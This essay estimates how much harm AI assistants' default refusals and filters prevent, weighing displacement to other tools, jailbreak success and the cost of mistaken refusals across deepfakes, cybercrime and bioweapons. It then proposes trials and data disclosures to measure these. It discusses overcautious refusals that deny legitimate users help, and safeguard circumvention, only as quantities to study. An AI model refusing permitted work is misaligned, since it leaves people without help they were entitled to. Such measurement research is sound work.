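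The best evidence for a high d comes from people who were already committed to making such images. MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other forums. They compared each forum's deepfake section with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of the forum's other sections that had matched the deepfake section's activity before the two events. After the events, the deepfake section on one forum received 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control. They concluded that activity had moved between sites without falling overall.

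MrDeepfakes had only about 48,700 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Its users could hardly account for an extra 737 posts a week on a single forum unless the site had recently been much busier than average. Better AI tools may explain part of the increase, and the synthetic control can't rule this out because it consists of sections devoted to other kinds of pornography. The rise on that forum also began in March, before either event. The study shows that enthusiasts had other places to go, but it doesn't measure d for someone who idly asks Grok for a picture.

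Within these ranges, d affects the result most. Moving it from one end of its range to the other changes the middle result by 210 units, compared with 150 for c and 50 for R and K together. Even with the least favourable values of the other terms, d* is 0.9, so a default refusal to make these images very probably reduces total harm.

### Novice cybercrime

For novice cybercrime, K matters most. It could be large because defenders and attackers ask similar questions, and nobody knows how many refusals leave a system exposed. The range for c is lower than the best audit results because the most profitable misuse often looks harmless. With middle values, d* is 0.63, which falls inside the range for d, so we can't tell from the evidence whether the safeguard helps.

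*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) comes closest to a real estimate. It models the cyberattacks people could carry out with an AI model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). It estimates the added harm at $67.9 billion a year with ordinary public access, $39.3 billion with safety filters and $135.8 billion with open weights. The filters therefore prevent an estimated $28.6 billion of harm a year compared with ordinary access, which implies that c is about 0.42.

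That value of c is an assumption, based on numbers that Anterola and colleagues call "uncited author priors". All the dollar figures also scale with an estimate of global cybercrime losses that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

The model assumes that filters prevent about 40% of the harm from simple, high-volume attacks such as phishing and email fraud, which account for about 73% of the modelled harm. This looks too generous, because Hughes and colleagues found that the forum members who profited from scams rarely needed a jailbreak. If filters prevented only 10% of the harm from these attacks, the total harm avoided would fall from $28.6 billion to about $13 billion. If half of the avoided harm reappeared through other tools, the net reduction would be about $6.6 billion.

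The model also leaves out AI's benefits to defenders, which matter for K. In one of the paper's sensitivity tests, defensive AI cancels half of the harm from simple attacks, a benefit of about $25 billion. If mistaken refusals took away a quarter of that benefit, the loss would roughly cancel everything the filters had achieved. The true loss could be much smaller, but this calculation shows why measuring K is as urgent as measuring the success rate of jailbreaks.

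### A rare catastrophic attack

The harm from a rare attack can be measured in expected deaths, the chance of an attack multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people gives a B of 1,000 expected deaths per year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives some idea of the possible scale of the harm. It asked 46 experts for the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That increase amounts to at least 950 expected deaths a year.

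With protections in place, the experts' estimate fell back to 0.4%, removing about 89% of the increase. The protections included legally required screening by companies that make DNA, as well as measures against jailbreaks. The scenario also required the most advanced models to have closed weights, which would take away an obvious substitute for assistants that refuse. The drop therefore isn't an estimate of what default refusals would achieve.

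More capable assistance doesn't raise the danger in proportion, either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of an outbreak would only double.

A skilled group needs less help than novices do, so AI may add less to its chance of success, but its attack could kill far more people. B could be 10 (a one-in-10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths) or 10,000 (a one-in-1,000 chance of 10 million deaths). With middle values for the other terms, the safeguard adds about 107 expected deaths if B is 10 and prevents about 2,590 if B is 10,000. Its net effect is zero when B is about 407. B influences the result far more than any other term does.

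### Why averages mislead

Suppose the chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people is 1% a year, and a safeguard lowers it to 0.73%. That saves 270 lives a year on average. But in more than 99 years out of 100, no attack happens, and the safeguard's only effect is the harm from blocked research. The chance of ten years without an attack is about 90% without the safeguard and 93% with it, so a decade without an attack is almost no evidence about whether the safeguard works.

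Averaging across users causes a different error. Suppose 99 casual users would each cause one unit of harm and one skilled group would cause 901. For the casual users c is 0.8 and d is 0.2, while for the group c is 0.2 and d is 0.8. An analyst who used the averages across all 100, about 0.79 for c and 0.21 for d, would estimate that the safeguard prevents 630 of the 1,000 units. It prevents only 99, because nearly all the harm comes from the group it hardly affects. Analysts should weight c and d by harm instead of by the number of users. This could matter even for image abuse, since CIR found that a few prolific accounts had posted a substantial share of the abusive pictures on X.

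### Why nobody has measured it

No published study appears to estimate how much net harm any default on an AI assistant prevents. Anterola and colleagues come closest, but they leave out displacement and mistaken refusals. They could not produce a figure for biological attacks because there are too few past attacks to check a model against.

HIV research shows what such an estimate requires. Three randomised trials found that circumcision lowered men's risk of catching HIV from women by about 60%. *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* (2009) then compared six models of the effect on populations where HIV was common. The models predicted that every 5 to 15 circumcisions would prevent one infection over ten years. Risk compensation made little difference if only circumcised men and their partners became less careful, but it greatly reduced the benefit if everyone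 did.

Even with good trials, the models' estimates depended on their assumptions. One model estimated 39 circumcisions per prevented infection in a simplified version and 11 in a revised version. For most AI safeguards, no trial has produced an effect estimate like the 60% figure for circumcision, so models of their net effect would rest largely on guesses.

Trials are missing partly because no company can follow its users to a rival's service. Serious outcomes are also rare and usually have several causes. An interrupted time series works best when only one thing changes, but companies often change the model, filters and interface together, so a fall in harm after an update could come from any of them.

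Databases of AI incidents can't be used to estimate the net effect, because they count reports rather than measure rates. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the totals for two of the largest. The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor had 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to harm. The two use different definitions and methods, so their totals aren't directly comparable.

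Changes in reporting can hide a change in harm. If a safeguard cuts real incidents by 20% while journalists become twice as likely to report each one, reports rise by 60%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that public attention inflates counts of reported incidents, and that coverage may later fall as AI becomes routine. It describes a similar problem with companies' own figures, since a company bans more accounts when it gets better at detecting misuse.

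Larger companies also tend to have more incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. ChatGPT has so many users that it could have many incidents but a low rate per user.

Some harms hardly appear in the databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a distinct event to report. A break reminder could therefore reduce dependence without changing the number of reported incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also notes that public databases lack activity logs and system details, so researchers often can't tell whether a safeguard was on when the harm occurred.

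### A staggered rollout of one default

A company could estimate the effect of a default it already plans to introduce by rolling it out in stages. Suppose it wants its chatbot to ask suicidal users who decline help what is stopping them from getting it, which chatbots rarely do now. The company would randomly divide accounts into four waves and turn on the question for one wave every three weeks. Everyone would keep the existing crisis referral throughout, and accounts still waiting would form the comparison group. Changes to the model would reach both groups at the same time, so they would not distort the comparison.

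The best outcome to measure would be hospital treatment for self-harm, whichever chatbot the person had used. The study would then count harm that occurred after a user left for a worse chatbot. The difference between the groups would be the net effect on users in the study, so researchers would not need to estimate each term of the equation separately.

A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is:

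People needed in each group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the average share of people with the outcome and δ is the difference the study should detect. A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level. If one user in 1,000 would otherwise need hospital treatment within a month and the new question prevented a fifth of those cases, the study would need about 360,000 people in each group.

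Contact with a crisis service is a more practical outcome to measure. Detecting an increase from 0.6% to 0.8% of users would require about 28,000 people in each group. If only 5% of eligible users agreed to let researchers follow them across services, the company would have to invite about 1.1 million people. That is close to OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. The low consent rate would be the main source of bias, because people who agree may be more willing to seek help than those who don't.

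### A comparison of states

Researchers could also study the 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by July 2026. They could survey teenagers before and after each law takes effect, and subtract the change in states without a law from the change in states with one. They could measure the share of teenagers who received sexual content or encouragement to self-harm from any chatbot in the past month. Asking about any chatbot would include teenagers who had switched to one with weaker safeguards.

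This design compares two changes, so it needs about twice as many people in each group, and the 16 in the formula becomes 32. Detecting a fall from 20% to 16% would take about 3,000 teenagers in each of four groups (before and after, with and without a law). Teenagers in the same state share schools and local news, so a safer target would be about 6,000 per group, or 24,000 interviews in total.

Hospital records would be much less sensitive. If chatbots contributed to 5% of teenagers' emergency visits for self-harm and a law prevented a fifth of those, total visits would fall by 1%. Researchers would need about 320,000 visits in each of the four groups to detect that drop, so a smaller study could find no effect even if the law had worked.

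The main bias comes from companies that apply one state's rules nationwide. California's law could change a chatbot for teenagers in Ohio too, which would make outcomes in the two states look similar and hide a real benefit. Researchers could reduce this bias by recording when each company changed its product in each state, and by analysing companies that made national changes separately from those that made state-specific ones.

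A synthetic control would suit a state whose law is unusual, but the number of comparison states limits how small the p-value can be. Researchers test the result by pretending that each comparison state had passed the law, then checking whether the real state's change stands out. With the 34 states that had no chatbot law as comparisons, the smallest possible p-value is 1/35, or about 0.03. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had only ten units in their test of the forum 4chan, so their p-value could not fall below 0.1. They marked 0.1 as significant because it was the lowest possible value, which is too generous.

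### Following refused users to other services

A panel study could estimate the displacement ratio, d, directly, which neither of these studies would do. Researchers could recruit adults who agree to install software that records their use of AI tools and related websites. With each participant's permission, the assistants' developers would supply the times of refusals. Researchers would then calculate the share of refused users who got the same help elsewhere within a week (s), and reviewers would rate how dangerous that help was (r).

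Comparing refused users with all other users can mislead, because people who are refused usually wanted something riskier. Many filters score each request and block those above a cutoff. Researchers could compare users whose requests scored just above the cutoff with users whose requests scored just below it, since those requests should be nearly alike.

The study would need about 300 requests on each side of the cutoff to detect a difference if 30% of blocked users and 20% of the others turned to another tool. If one participant in 200 sent such a request each month, collecting 600 requests would take 20,000 participants six months. The same panel could estimate u, the share of people with a legitimate request who don't find equally good help in time.

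The panel's main bias is that skilled offenders won't install monitoring software. It would probably produce a good estimate of d for ordinary users but one that is much too low for organised crime, for which forum discussions and the prices of illegal services would still be the best evidence.

Comparisons away from the cutoff could suffer from a hidden cause, such as a stronger intention to do harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes a check called the E-value:

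E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the probability of the outcome in one group divided by its probability in the other. If refused users were 1.5 times as likely as other users to visit an undressing site, the E-value would be about 2.4. Stronger intent could explain the whole difference if it made both a refusal and a visit at least 2.4 times as likely. That is quite plausible here, so an RR of 1.5 would be weak evidence that refusals cause people to switch to such sites.

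### The ethics of withholding a safeguard

Randomly withholding a protection is easiest to defend when informed people disagree about whether the protection helps. They can disagree about the new question for suicidal users, which might help those users or drive them away. There is no such disagreement about refusing to help with a biological weapon, so no company should turn that refusal off for a random half of its users. In a trial of protections against fake intimate images, the people pictured would bear the risk without having agreed to take part. Researchers should instead study accidental gaps in those protections, as they did with Grok.

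A company could also run a safer experiment by relaxing an overcautious filter for a random group of users in a low-risk subject, such as basic biology, and measuring what they gain. This would help estimate K without withholding any protection that matters.

Someone in a crisis can't easily give meaningful consent, so companies should ask for it earlier, such as when a person opens an account. An independent board should be able to stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse. These precautions take time, but giving everyone an untested default at once also exposes people to unknown risks, and without a comparison group nobody learns whether it hurt them.

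### Data that companies could release

Companies could release much of the missing data without publishing anyone's conversations. The most useful figures for each default would be:

- the number of requests it covers and the number it blocks;
- the share of blocked requests that were legitimate, based on a random sample;
- how often blocked users try again, succeed or stop using the product;
- the dates of every change to the model and its filters.

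Reviewers would need to check only 1,000 randomly chosen blocked requests to estimate the share that were legitimate to within about three percentage points. They should also check some requests that the filter allowed, because a sample of blocked requests doesn't include the harmful ones the filter missed.

For crisis defaults, D'Rosario (2025) wants companies to disclose how their systems direct high-risk conversations and what happens afterwards (*AI's Next Safety Test*). Companies usually know only how the conversations were directed. Crisis services could provide some information about what happened next by asking callers how they found the crisis line's number, without asking for a name or a transcript.

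Outside evaluators could handle more sensitive records if they worked within the company. They could read a sample of refusals, check whether the company had labeled them correctly, and publish totals that leave out very small groups. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* describes access to such internal audit data as the most direct way to learn how often systems fail. It also recommends recording near misses, as aviation does. For an assistant, a near miss might be a dangerous answer that the output filter blocked.

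Evaluators could also test the assumptions in the cybercrime model, including how often jailbreaks succeed, impostors pass identity checks and criminals take over approved accounts. Anterola and colleagues calculate that to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be under ordinary public access. Only the companies and the evaluators they give access to can check whether any product comes close to that level.
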